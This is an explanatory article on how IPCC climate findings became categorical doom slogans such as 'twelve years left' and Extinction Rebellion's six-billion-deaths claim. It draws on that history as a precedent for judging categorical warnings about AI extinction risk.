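# Climate doom warnings as a precedent for categorical warnings about AI

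## What counts as a categorical warning, and why climate is the comparison

Climate doom warnings are public statements that climate change will bring mass death, the collapse of society or human extinction, often by a stated year. They spread widely between 2018 and 2020, after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments, published its special report on 1.5°C of global warming (SR15). SR15 gave many of its findings as ranges and probabilities and tied them to assumptions about future emissions. Some activists, politicians and headline writers turned the findings into flat statements about what would happen and when. Many climate scientists objected to these statements, although they considered the danger of climate change serious.

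The episode now comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence. Some AI researchers and campaigners warn that systems more capable than people could escape human control and kill everyone, and a few say they will. Opponents reply that the climate movement issued warnings of this kind too. People who share the worry about AI study the episode in the hope of avoiding its mistakes. Climate is a better comparison than most earlier scares because anyone can check its slogans against the written scientific assessment behind them and see what changed.

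### Categorical, probabilistic and conditional claims

A categorical claim is a statement, with no probability attached, that something will happen, or will happen unless somebody meets a demand. Guy McPherson, a retired ecology professor, made one in a 2018 interview when he predicted "no humans on Earth by 2026". McIntosh (2020), a Glasgow academic, cites it in *Denial and Alarmism in the Near-Term Extinction and Collapse Debate* as a case where alarm arguably becomes fantasy. The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a categorical claim about AI.

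A probabilistic claim gives an outcome a probability or a range. In the summary for policymakers of *Global Warming of 1.5 ºC*, Allen, Babiker and colleagues (2018) judged it "unlikely" that past emissions alone would cause 1.5°C of warming, which in the IPCC's vocabulary means a chance of at most 33%. Someone who gives an AI catastrophe a 10% chance within a decade is also making a probabilistic claim.

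In a conditional claim, an outcome follows if something else happens first. Allen and colleagues, for instance, wrote that human-caused warming would stop over a period of decades if the world brought its net CO2 emissions to zero and kept them there while the warming effect of other pollutants declined. Dahlgren's *Is AI safety the new climate change?* quotes a conditional claim about AI that the physicist Max Tegmark made in November 2025. Tegmark said the chance that humans lose control is "definitely over 90%" if companies stay free to launch superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) with no regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration.

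Tegmark's statement is both conditional and probabilistic, as are many findings in SR15, so grammar alone does not settle which type a claim belongs to. The book title begins with "if". In *What Is To Be Done about Doomsday?*, Scrutton reports a similar conditional from the US lawmaker Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who said the world would end in 12 years "if we don't address climate change". Both count as categorical here because the "if" covers only the refusal of what the speaker is asking for, and both present the outcome as certain once that refusal happens. A number gives a listener something definite to dispute, but it does not make a claim well founded. Tegmark's 90% is one researcher's judgement, offered in an interview.

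### How the IPCC expresses uncertainty

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988, and 195 countries now belong to it. Hundreds of scientists volunteer to assess the published literature for the IPCC, which does no research of its own, and thousands more review their drafts. According to the IPCC (2024), the scientists who write its reports may present projections and discuss the implications of different responses, but they do not tell policymakers what to do. Campaigners therefore have to add any demand for action by a particular year themselves.

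IPCC authors use a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty, usually called calibrated language. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the rules, which separate confidence from likelihood. Confidence is how well founded a finding is. Authors rate the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and the agreement among experts and studies (low, medium or high), then choose one of five confidence levels from "very low" to "very high". Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading these levels as probabilities. Likelihood is a probability, and each likelihood term has a numerical range.

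| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

"Likely" is weaker than it sounds in conversation. It means a probability of about 66% or more, so a likely outcome may have up to about a one-in-three chance of not happening.

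The best-known finding in SR15 combines a likelihood and a confidence rating in one sentence. The IPCC's *Headline Statements* from the report estimate that warming would likely reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at its current rate, and add "high confidence" in brackets. The finding is hard to turn into a slogan because it contains an assumption about the future, a 22-year range, a probability of at least 66% that warming reaches 1.5°C within that range, and a separate judgment about the quality of the science. The estimate is now largely of historical interest, since *The hard road back from overshoot*, a 2026 feature in *Nature Climate Change*, already describes global temperatures as moving beyond 1.5°C.

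Scientists can follow this guidance without sounding mild. Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage authors to report the improbable extremes of a distribution, called its tails, because an unlikely outcome can matter a great deal if it is large or irreversible. They also allow authors to state a finding as plain fact when the evidence is overwhelming. So even by IPCC standards, a categorical sentence is an error only when it claims more than the evidence supports.

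The system has known defects. Mastrandrea and colleagues themselves cite evidence that readers interpret "likely" differently depending on how bad the outcome would be. Janzwood notes in *Confident, likely, or both?* that critics found the rules unevenly applied in the IPCC's fifth assessment and the distinctions between the scales unclear. Researchers still build on the guidance. In *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026) offer a procedure for applying it to climate policy. The guidance is useful here because it makes clear what the scientists claimed, so that slogans can be compared with those claims.

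### Four changes that turn a finding into a slogan

A graded finding can become a flat warning through any of four changes, alone or together. Later sections check each climate and AI case for these changes.

Climate scientists distinguish projections from predictions. Under the IPCC definition, reproduced in the European Commission Joint Research Centre's *Climate projection*, a projection depends on a scenario of future emissions, and the scenario rests on assumptions that may or may not come true. The 2030–2052 estimate, for example, assumed that warming would continue at about 0.2°C per decade. A warning that leaves out this assumption turns a statement about where the present course leads into a prophecy. This is awkward for campaigners, because if people heed the warning and emissions fall, the prophecy looks false, although the original projection does not.

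**Reporting one end of a range.** *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces the "twelve years" slogan to the near end of a range of 12 to 34 years. A speaker who quotes only the 12 has invented nothing, so the omission is hard to spot and easy to defend. Someone who wanted to play down the danger could quote the 34 with equal justification.

One kind of categorical warning replaces a gradual scale with a threshold. SR15 describes risks that rise with temperature. Allen and colleagues projected one Arctic summer free of sea ice per century at 1.5°C and at least one per decade at 2°C. They expected coral reefs to decline by a further 70–90% at 1.5°C and by more than 99% at 2°C. These figures do not show a threshold of safety at 1.5°C. Myles Allen, an Oxford professor and a lead author of SR15, objected that the IPCC had drawn no boundary there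 "beyond which lie climate dragons" (quoted in Scrutton). Asayama and colleagues call this supposed threshold an illusory cliff.

Some thresholds are real, however. According to the same summary, warming of around 1.5°C to 2°C could trigger irreversible loss of the Greenland ice sheet or instability in Antarctica (medium confidence), with several metres of sea level rise over hundreds to thousands of years. The mistake is therefore to present a single threshold when the evidence shows risk growing gradually with warming, with some possible thresholds at different temperatures and on very different timescales.

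A warning can become categorical by replacing a probability with certainty, as when "likely" becomes "will". *Deep Adaptation*, a 2018 paper by the business school professor Jem Bendell that was downloaded half a million times within a year, went further and described "inevitable near-term social collapse". Certainty also makes a claim easier to refute. If forecasters rate a hundred outcomes at 66%, about 34 should not occur, so one non-occurrence does not refute the forecasts, but it is enough to refute a categorical claim.

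Tegmark's statement becomes "we will lose control of AI" if someone just drops the condition about the missing regulator and rounds 90% up to certainty. Many AI warnings don't start from a published assessment with stated ranges, so they have to be compared with whatever conditions and probabilities the speaker gives elsewhere at greater length. The four changes concern only the form of a claim, so a slogan that has gone through all of them may still turn out true.

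### Alarmism and doomism

Alarmism means stating a danger as larger, nearer or more certain than the cited evidence supports. A frightening statement is not alarmist if the evidence supports it. In an interview that McIntosh quotes, the climate scientist Michael Mann insists that scientists' message is alarming but that good scientists are not alarmists. People often disagree about which statements are alarmist. When the BBC profiled Bendell and his followers, Myles Allen compared the science in *Deep Adaptation* to that of the anti-vaccine campaign. In the same feature, Will Steffen, a retired scientist who had served on the Australian Climate Commission, suggested that Bendell might be "ahead of the game".

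Doomism is the belief that it is too late to prevent the catastrophe and that action is therefore pointless. Mann and Hotez, in *Action on climate change faces new threat*, argue that it persuades would-be advocates to give up and so serves the interests of polluters. Lamb (2020) classifies this belief as "surrender" in a typology of arguments for delaying climate policy, alongside arguments that shift responsibility to others, favour weak solutions or dwell on the costs of acting. On that reading, doomism leads to the same policy as the defence of fossil fuels, though for opposite reasons.

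Alarmism and doomism call for different objections. A critic can answer an alarmist by showing that the source does not contain the claimed number, date or certainty. That may not persuade a doomist, who can have every present-day fact right and still be wrong about what remains possible. The useful reply to doomism is that action still changes the outcome, and SR15's graded risks support this, because 1.5°C of warming is less harmful than 2°C. The effects should differ as well. Alarmism usually comes with a demand. Roger Hallam, a co-founder of the civil disobedience movement Extinction Rebellion, spoke of billions of deaths while asking how to avoid extinction. An exaggerated warning of that sort may bring people out to protest and later reduce trust in the movement, while doomism would be expected to keep them from protesting at all.

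A warning can both exaggerate the evidence and treat disaster as inevitable. Bendell's critics charged that he had overstated the science, and he also presented collapse as beyond prevention, though he urged people to prepare for it. In AI debates, the word "doomer" adds to the confusion. Dahlgren uses it for people who expect an apocalypse and names Yudkowsky as the archetype. But Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop anyone from building the technology, which makes sense only if prevention is still possible. Their claim is therefore not doomism as defined here, though it may be wrong in other ways.

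### Two uses of the climate precedent

People who bring up climate in arguments about AI are doing one of two things, and they do not always notice which.

Some writers use the climate comparison to advise AI campaigners. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a veteran of climate work, lists lessons for AI safety advocates, including "We built a cliff that wasn't there". When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, the essayist recalls, the movement had to explain in a hurry that it had not lost. Others mostly treat the climate movement as a model to copy. Cathy Rogers of the research group Social Change Lab told Transformer, for its article *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, that the climate movement's variety of strategies and tactics was a key lesson. *Messages, frames and messengers* proposes an AI counterpart of Climate Outreach, a British body that turns audience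 research into free messaging guides. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to communicate AI risk, lists climate with civil rights and gun rights among the causes whose campaigners got their issue onto the political agenda.

Others treat the precedent as evidence about whether the new warning is true. James Lewis, in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, lists the population bomb, peak oil and "extinction rebellions" among catastrophes that never occurred, and dismisses the existential threat from AI as the latest panic. The partisan newsletter The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* describes AI doomerism as "the climate template". The blogger Scott Alexander, at Astral Codex Ten, replies to such arguments that other warnings came true, and that people worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol. One failed alarm is almost no evidence about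 the next unless somebody shows that false alarms outnumber neglected dangers. The climate precedent can also be a reason to take AI warnings seriously. The environmental writer Bill McKibben, whom The Dossier quotes in order to mock, said that the failure to heed early climate warnings was a reason to think AI through.

The two uses need different kinds of support. Advice about campaigning depends on how audiences respond, and it could be sound whether or not AI is dangerous. An inference about truth depends on the track record of comparable warnings and, far more, on direct evidence about AI, which studies of audiences can't provide. Both uses involve the cry-wolf effect, in which people lose trust in later warnings after earlier ones appear to have been false. Asayama and colleagues feared that climate deadlines would cause it. If people discount a warning about AI because they remember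 the "twelve years" deadline, campaigners have a practical problem even if the inference is poor.

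## How an IPCC report became "twelve years left"

The "twelve years" runs from 2018, when the IPCC published SR15, to 2030, a year the report uses in two ways. It is the start of the range of dates for reaching 1.5°C of warming, and it is also an emissions milestone in scenarios that hold warming to about that level. The slogan merged the two into one deadline, which does not appear in the report's headline statements.

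### The year 2030 in SR15

The year 2030 is the early end of SR15's likely range for when warming reaches 1.5C, 2030–2052, which assumes that warming continues at its current rate. Carbon Brief's *The IPCC's special report on climate change at 1.5C* points out that the estimate refers to the long-term average, not the first single year at that temperature, so the record heat of 2024 did not by itself prove it wrong.

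The 2030 milestone for emissions comes from scenarios in which a great deal changes. Climate modellers construct possible courses of future emissions, called pathways, and work out which ones keep warming within a limit. Allen and colleagues reported that in pathways with no or limited overshoot of 1.5°C, net global CO2 emissions fall by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030 and reach zero around 2050. Overshoot means passing the limit and later returning below it, and "limited" here means by less than 0.1°C. In the middle half of these pathways, emissions fall by 40–60% by 2030 and reach net zero between 2045 and 2055.

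In the same summary, pathways that keep warming below 2°C cut emissions by about 25% by 2030 and reach net zero around 2070. A world that cut emissions by 35% by 2030 would miss the 1.5°C benchmark but still be ahead of most 2°C pathways. The benchmark is one point on an emissions pathway, and cuts made in 2031 would still reduce warming.

One of the headline statements does resemble a deadline. The IPCC wrote, with high confidence, that the world can avoid overshooting 1.5°C and relying on large-scale CO2 removal only if global CO2 emissions start to decline "well before 2030". That deadline is for emissions to start falling, and it comes earlier than the date in the slogan. Missing it would mean a period above 1.5°C, with the damage that brings, and more CO2 to remove afterwards, which is much less severe than the end of the world.

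### Rival routes to twelve

Asayama and colleagues trace the twelve years to SR15's estimate of when warming would reach 1.5°C, which they treat as the last stage of a long effort to quantify dangerous climate change. In the UN climate convention of 1992, governments undertook to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate but did not define it. Policymakers came to express the danger as a temperature, at first 2°C and, after the Paris Agreement of 2015, also 1.5°C. Some years before that agreement, scientists had discovered that peak warming rises almost in proportion to the total CO2 that people have emitted. This let them restate a temperature limit as a carbon budget, the total that people can still emit for a given chance of staying below the limit. Finally, researchers calculated how long the world had before it reached a given temperature at the current rate of warming,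 and SR15's range of 12 to 34 years drew on that work.

Other accounts derive the twelve years from emissions. Axios' *Climate scientists refute 12-year deadline to curb global warming* counts them from 2018 to the deadline for the 45% benchmark. CNN's *Fact-checking Trump, AOC climate claims* mentions both the benchmark and the earliest likely year for 1.5°C. Both derivations give 12, so a speaker who says "twelve years" could mean either. The difference matters because the temperature date is about when warming reaches 1.5°C if nobody acts, while the benchmark is about how much people must have cut emissions by then.

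Myles Allen, the SR15 lead author responsible for this finding, spent several days in October 2018 explaining to government delegates what the IPCC could and could not claim about it. In *Why protesters should be wary of '12 years to climate breakdown' rhetoric* (2019), he explains the calculation for a general reader. The time left before warming reaches 1.5°C is the remaining warming divided by the rate of warming. With 1.0°C of warming so far and a rate of 0.2°C per decade, that is (1.5 − 1.0) ÷ 0.2 = 2.5 decades, or 25 years. Allen used slightly higher values for both quantities and arrived at a date around 2040.

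He added that warming might already be 1.2°C and rising by 0.25°C per decade, well within the uncertainty. That gives (1.5 − 1.2) ÷ 0.25 = 1.2 decades, or 12 years. These two modest changes to the inputs, both in the same direction, halve the time. SR15's likely range for warming so far was 0.8°C to 1.2°C, and starting from 0.8°C, an equally modest change the other way, gives 35 years at the central rate.

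A countdown based on the carbon budget has a different weakness, because somebody has to choose the budget. SR15 contains four possible budgets, counted from the end of 2017, which differ in the chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C and in how global temperature is measured. One measure uses air temperature everywhere, while the other uses air temperature over land and water temperature at the sea surface. Annual emissions were about 42 billion tonnes of CO2 (GtCO2), so dividing each budget by 42 gives the years left.

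| Temperature measure | Chance of staying below 1.5°C | Budget (GtCO2) | Years at 42 GtCO2 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air everywhere | 66% | 420 | 10.0 |
| Air everywhere | 50% | 580 | 13.8 |
| Air over land, water at sea | 66% | 570 | 13.6 |
| Air over land, water at sea | 50% | 770 | 18.3 |

None of the four equals 12 years. A single paragraph of SR15 could have justified starting a clock at ten years or at eighteen. Choosing between a 66% and a 50% chance of staying below 1.5°C means deciding how much risk to accept, which is not a scientific question. If emissions stopped when the ten-year clock reached zero, the chance of staying below 1.5°C would still be about two in three, so a clock at zero doesn't mean that the world has exceeded the limit.

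The uncertainties are as large as the budgets. Allen and colleagues put the uncertainty from the climate's response to emissions at 400 GtCO2 in either direction, or nine and a half years of emissions. With that uncertainty alone, the smallest budget could last anywhere from about six months to more than nineteen years. Uncertainty about past warming adds 250 GtCO2 either way, and future emissions of other gases could shift the budget by another 250 GtCO2. Thawing permafrost and methane from wetlands could reduce it by up to 100 GtCO2 this century.

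Dividing by 42 also assumes that emissions stay at the full rate until the budget runs out. If they fell in a straight line to zero, they would average half that rate, and the 580 GtCO2 budget would last twice as long, nearly 28 years. So the same budget can be presented as "fourteen years left" or as a plan to reach net zero in the mid-2040s.

In its next major assessment, in 2021, the IPCC estimated that the world could emit 460 GtCO2 from the beginning of that year and still have an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. That was equal to 11.5 years of emissions, according to a Carbon Brief explainer republished by Bangkok Tribune. The comparable 2018 budget would have had about eleven years left by then, so the science had hardly changed. But a campaigner could have announced "twelve years" again, three years after the first announcement, and cited the IPCC with as much justification as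 before.

### From the report to "the world is gonna end"

The Guardian covered SR15 on 8 October 2018 under the headline "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN", which Asayama and colleagues cite as their example of the deadline in the press. The headline attributes the deadline to the UN and includes no range, probability or assumption about the rate of warming. But "limit" is weaker than "prevent", so a careful reader could take the headline to mean that some harm was coming anyway and that the next twelve years would affect how much, which is a fair account of the science.

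Other outlets gave different numbers. A Carbon Brief press digest from that October includes a report that the world had "barely 10 years" to get climate change under control, and notes a similar emphasis at CNN. New York magazine ran a piece by David Wallace-Wells with a headline about "climate genocide". The Nation's *Apocalyptic Climate Reporting Completely Misses the Point* objected that such coverage hid how much people could still do. It argued that SR15's findings still allowed for most people to live in a better world than today's if governments made the right political choices.

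The time limit came partly from scientists. Piers Forster, who helped draft SR15, told the University of Leeds that warming above 1.5°C would be a huge risk and that "to prevent it we must halve our emissions in 10 years". His deadline was for preventing warming beyond 1.5°C, but repeating only the part about halving emissions in 10 years turns it into a general deadline for saving the climate.

By April 2019 Allen was hearing campaigners say that the IPCC had given the world twelve years before an irreversible slide into climate chaos. SR15's finding about 2030 included neither an irreversible slide nor chaos. He complained that slogan writers were vague about whether chaos would arrive after twelve years or whether people had twelve years to avert it. A colleague's 11-year-old had come home in tears after someone told her that civilisation might not survive long enough for her to have children.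 Asayama and colleagues connect the deadline headlines with the school strikes, Extinction Rebellion's civil disobedience, the proposal for a Green New Deal in the United States and the UK parliament's declaration of a climate emergency. A Canadian university and a German research institute put countdown clocks on their websites. A photograph in Grist shows that a clock in central London was still counting down to 2030 in 2023.

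The best-known version came from Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, then a new member of Congress, in January 2019. She was discussing the difference between generations with the writer Ta-Nehisi Coates at a New York event in honour of Martin Luther King. As quoted in Sloat's *AOC's "12 Years" Comment Is From This UN Report From October 2018*, her sentence about the world ending in twelve years begins with young people "looking up, and we're like". In American speech "we're like" introduces an attitude as often as a quotation. In the longer transcript in Grabien's *Ocasio-Cortez on Millennials*, she goes on to express impatience with people whose biggest concern is how to pay for climate policy, and makes a comparison to the Second World War. She was voicing her generation's exasperation with an argument about cost.

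The reports left out most of that. The Hill's *Ocasio-Cortez* stated the end of the world as a plain conditional in its headline and reported that she had warned the planet would be destroyed within a dozen years. Grabien kept "we're like" in its headline but dropped it from its opening line, which also turned "if we don't address climate change" into a demand on the government. CNN paired her remark with a joke by President Trump, who had asked during a cold spell for some "good old fashioned Global Warming", and presented the two as opposite extremes. It also reported that journalists on the right had mocked her timeline.

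Her spokesman, Corbin Trent, told Axios that people could "quibble about the phraseology" but that climate change was already causing problems. He did not defend the sentence as a forecast. Someone who had heard the whole exchange would probably have understood that she was exaggerating for effect. But because she said "12 years" three months after a famous UN report, she seemed to be citing a source, which she would not have if she had said the world would end "any day now."

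Taken alone, the sentence shows all four of the changes described earlier. It omits the assumption about the current rate of warming and gives only the lower end of the 12–34 year range. It also presents a gradual rise in risk as a single moment of destruction and replaces "likely" with certainty.

### What the scientists objected to

Axios asked several climate scientists about the deadline that same month. They were commenting on the rigid timetable in general, not on Ocasio-Cortez in particular. Kate Marvel, then at NASA, said that "climate change isn't a cliff we fall off — it's a slope we slide down". She also defended part of what Ocasio-Cortez meant, saying that decisions in the next decade would determine how bad things got. Andrea Dutton of the University of Florida blamed the media for latching onto the number because it conveyed urgency, and called the result a complete mischaracterisation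 of the report.

Gavin Schmidt, who directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, was blunter: "All the time-limited frames are bullshit." He explained that nothing special happens when a carbon budget runs out, because the costs of emissions just keep rising, and that no temperature separates "fine" from "catastrophic". This overstates the case a little, since SR15 allowed that 1.5°C to 2°C of warming might trigger ice-sheet instabilities. But the IPCC attached no year to those instabilities, so they don't support a deadline of 2030.

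Allen objected partly because of what would happen when 2030 came. On the fast assumptions, the world would by then have warmed by about another quarter of a degree, roughly as much as it had since the 1990s. He said this would not feel like Armageddon to most of the teenagers then on strike, and he wondered what they would think in 2030, when they would be taxpayers. He made an exception for the unlucky people hit hardest by the damage. He worried less about any date than about political breakdown over the injustice of that uneven damage as warming went from two degrees to three.

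He suggested a different way to make young people's anger effective. Each year without cuts adds about 40 billion tonnes of CO2 that today's teenagers may have to remove from the air to preserve corals or Arctic ice. At £200 a tonne, towards the low end of his range of £150 to £500, the bill would be £8 trillion a year, close to what the world then spent on energy. This kind of warning is alarming and quantified, but it has no deadline that can pass, because the bill keeps growing. The figure does depend on a disputable price for a technology that hardly exists at scale.

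Several of the same people thought twelve years was too generous. Marvel told Axios, "We have no time," because climate change had already arrived. Katharine Hayhoe of Texas Tech University worried that people would think twelve years was long enough for them to relax at first. Allen read SR15 as meaning that "we have to act now" and might still fail, because the scenarios in which emissions halve by 2030 have only a one-in-two to two-in-three chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C.

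So the slogan could mislead people by exaggerating the danger of what would happen in 2030 and also by understating how urgently emissions cuts had to start.

Allen, who supported the school strikes, noted that speaking up carried a risk, because whenever scientists criticise environmental slogans, a shrinking group of opponents seizes on their words to dismiss the whole issue. A few months later, Asayama and colleagues accused the IPCC and most climate scientists of staying silent and so appearing to endorse the deadline, and they urged the IPCC to challenge it in public. The IPCC is cautious because its rules bar it from recommending policies. But correcting a misquotation of its own findings is not a policy recommendation, and individual scientists such as Allen and Schmidt had already corrected this one in a few sentences.

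### Do deadlines work?

Asayama and colleagues had a second objection, which would apply even to an accurate deadline. They argued that a government facing a deadline can either cut emissions, which slows warming, or look for an extension. An easy extension is to permit overshoot. The relevant date then becomes when the world returns to 1.5°C, perhaps many decades after first passing it, so nobody has to admit failure.

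Solar geoengineering, which means reflecting sunlight away from the Earth to cool it, offers another. It could hold the temperature down without any cut in CO2, and Asayama and colleagues compare this to a loan that people can repay only by later removing carbon on a large scale. They cite psychological research in which people short of time or money focus on the pressing need, neglect the rest and borrow too much.

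They also feared the politics of emergency. People who declare an emergency call for "action" without specifying any, so others can decide what to do, and in the worst case they might use the emergency to justify geoengineering or more authoritarian government. A single date also tempts politicians to judge every policy by whether it meets the deadline and to forget whether it is fair. The alarm appeals mostly to people who are already alarmed and puts off others whose support a lasting policy needs. People would become distrustful when the date passed without the expected disaster.

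The article is a short commentary that argues from plausible mechanisms and has no data of its own. The research on scarcity concerns individuals, who may borrow for reasons that do not apply to governments. The article's claims about what audiences feel need experimental evidence, which a later section discusses.

Mike Hulme, a Cambridge geographer and one of the five authors, restated the case to Grist in 2025, after the first full year above 1.5°C. He considered the target 99% impossible from the day governments adopted it. He worried that people who had treated 1.5°C as all that mattered would now conclude that it was too late and turn cynical. He pointed to the UN's development goals, which also have a 2030 date. Nobody claims that there are only five years left to reduce poverty, and people will keep working on the goals if they are missed. Hulme would rather promote faster decarbonisation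 without an artificial deadline.

That may go too far. A deadline lets voters see whether a government kept its promise, which is why the development goals have dates. A deadline becomes a problem when people believe that effort after it is useless.

Defenders of the slogan can argue that deadlines can be effective in activism even if they are scientifically flawed. Most people understand a deadline more easily than a carbon budget in gigatonnes. Axios made the point about effectiveness at the end of its article and noted that proponents of climate action had widely adopted the twelve-year deadline. Critics partly agree. Asayama and colleagues accept that a deadline may increase the sense of urgency and cite the youth movement as evidence, and Hulme allowed that the 1.5°C target may have had some mobilising power at first.

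The effect of the number itself is harder to judge. Strikes and emergency declarations multiplied in the months after SR15, but the report's actual findings, heavy press coverage and new organisations with energetic leaders may also have contributed. The timing does not show that the slogan made the movement grow, or that "halve emissions by 2030" would have been less effective.

### The 1.5°C target in 2026

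Eight years after SR15, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) no longer thinks warming can be kept below 1.5°C, the target behind the slogan. In November 2025, UNEP's *The world is likely to exceed a key global warming target soon* (2025) still said only that the world was likely to pass 1.5°C within the next decade. According to Eos, *Limiting Overshoot*, published on 2 September 2026, was the first report in which UNEP called staying below 1.5°C impossible instead of unlikely. UNEP's annual Emissions Gap Report, which compares countries' plans with what their climate goals require, followed in October. Its executive summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), describes exceedance of 1.5°C as "imminent and unavoidable".

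This is a categorical claim from an official scientific body, and the evidence supports it. Carrier Management (2026) reported that long-term warming is now 1.4°C. At the rates Allen used, 0.2°C to 0.25°C per decade, another 0.1°C would take four or five years, so the world would pass 1.5°C in about 2030 or 2031.

"Twelve years" now looks close to right as a forecast of when warming would reach 1.5°C, and Allen's best estimate of around 2040 looks too late. The campaigners who picked the near end of the range happened to pick the better number, but they were wrong about what passing 1.5°C would mean. In UNEP's assessment, passing it does not mark "a single uniform state of risk", and every further fraction of a degree and every further year above the limit raises the danger of irreversible change, which is what Marvel meant by a slope.

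UNEP has replaced the lost pathway with a "lowest possible" overshoot scenario. It has a 66% chance of holding peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C and about a 50% chance of bringing it back to 1.5°C or lower by 2100. Greenhouse gas emissions would have to fall from their 2025 level by 18% by 2030, 45% by 2035 and 69% by 2040. Countries' new pledges, if fully carried out, would cut emissions by 5–8% by 2030 and 11–15% by 2035. Net CO2 emissions would still need to reach zero around 2050, as in SR15. People would also have to remove roughly 320 GtCO2 from the air over the century, more than seven years of emissions at the 2018 rate, and UNEP is uncertain whether they could.

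Because of the delay, emissions now have to fall faster. The previous benchmark, a cut of 43% from 2019 levels by 2030, required an average fall of 5.0% a year. The new scenario requires 5.7% a year between 2025 and 2035 and leads to a higher peak temperature. Rogelj (2026), who contributed to the report, warned against misreading the 2035 gap between pledges and the 1.5°C scenario. The gap is now 16 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent, instead of the 25 billion it would have been under the previous year's scenario, because the new scenario allows more emissions in 2035.

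Asayama and colleagues had predicted a similar extension, in which warming could temporarily overshoot the limit and the deadline would become the date for returning to it. That doesn't confirm the mechanism they proposed. UNEP attributes the loss of the old pathway to decades of insufficient cuts, and doesn't suggest that governments cut less because activists had given them a date. The extension is already in doubt, because the new scenario assumes stringent action from 2025, and global emissions that year were about the same as in 2024. UNEP warns that without such action this pathway will be lost too.

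Advocates have had to explain why a limit they called essential still matters now that the world has lost its chance to stay under it. Most now speak of returning to it. Argus Media reported that Inger Andersen, UNEP's executive director, kept 1.5°C as the goal and said it must be "approached from above". Global Issues' *Global warming will breach 1.5°C* (2026) quotes António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, as insisting that "overshoot is not surrender". A campaigner had used almost the same words to Common Dreams in September. *UNEP Report Warns World is Soon to Exceed 1.5°C* (2026), from the World Resources Institute, a research organisation, likewise stresses that temperatures can still come back down. Anne Olhoff, another co-author of the October report, described the risk as a matter of degree. *Five Facts You Need To Know From The U.N.'s Major Emissions Gap* (Shah, 2026) quotes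 her as saying that the longer the world waits, the larger the risk to the Paris goal.

Bill Hare, a former IPCC lead author who heads the research group Climate Analytics, accepted that breaching 1.5°C was inevitable but was not satisfied with the new message. In Climate Analytics' *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026), he complained that UNEP's September report described the problem without showing how to get out of it. His group wanted governments to hear that the greatest possible effort could halt warming by mid-century and bring it well below 1.5°C by 2100.

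Climate findings are being simplified again, this time in a way that suggests giving up. The UN's own information office for Western Europe announced UNEP's October findings under the title *The 1.5°C goal of the Paris Agreement is no longer viable* (2026). UNEP had found only that the world could no longer meet the goal without a substantial overshoot. It put the chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100 at about 50% on its most ambitious pathway.

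## Extinction Rebellion's claims of billions of deaths

The best-known death toll from the "twelve years" period came from a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion (XR), the British civil disobedience movement. XR held its first demonstration on 31 October 2018, three weeks after SR15 came out. Kalaugher (2019), in *Climate scientist or climate activist*, puts the crowd in London's Parliament Square at about 1,500. XR demands that the government "tell the truth" by declaring a climate and ecological emergency, cut greenhouse gas emissions to net zero by 2025, and set up a citizens' assembly and follow its decisions. According to Extinction Rebellion UK's *BBC Tell the Truth* (2019), the first demand also applies to the media. XR's demand that others tell the truth invited people to check its own statements, which they began to do in 2019.

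Roger Hallam, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion (XR), was an organic farmer who turned to activism after his business in Wales failed, which he blamed on extreme weather. This account comes from *Climate activism has a cult problem*, a hostile memoir in The Free Press by former XR spokesperson Zion Lights. Hallam had also studied the history of civil disobedience and planned XR's mass arrests on that model. In 2019 he claimed that children would die within 10 to 20 years. That August he made a larger claim on HARDtalk, a BBC interview programme with an international audience.

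In the transcript from BBC World News (2019), Hallam first presented billions of deaths as a possibility, then as a scientific prediction. He said that today's teenagers had another 50 to 70 years to live, and that by then there "could be only a billion people left". A little later he told the presenter, Stephen Sackur, that he was talking about "the slaughter, death and starvation of six billion people this century", and added, "That's what the science predicts."

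His shorter-term warnings varied in the same way. At one point he said that mass starvation and social collapse would follow unless the global economy changed fundamentally within ten years, but at another he said, with no condition, that "we're facing mass starvation in the next ten years". When Sackur objected that he was putting a political interpretation on the science, Hallam denied this and compared himself to a doctor telling a patient about a cancer: "that's not a message, it's the science". The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a doctor's prognosis draws on the records of many earlier patients with the same disease, and nobody has records of earlier industrial civilisations that warmed by several degrees.

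### Where the six billion came from

The figure of six billion deaths assumes that about seven billion people are alive, that the planet can support only one billion, and that the rest will die. The one billion came from remarks by scientists. XR later explained that Hallam had been referring to a Guardian interview of May 2019 with Johan Rockström, director of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. The newspaper first quoted Rockström as saying it was difficult to see how a world 4°C warmer could accommodate "a billion people or even half of that".

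After HARDtalk aired, Rockström asked the Guardian for a correction because the journalist had misheard "eight" as "a". In the corrected sentence, he doubts that such a world could accommodate "eight billion people or maybe even half of that". This lowers the implied loss from more than seven billion people to perhaps four billion. Hallam could not have known this in August, but his main source no longer supported his number once the Guardian made the correction.

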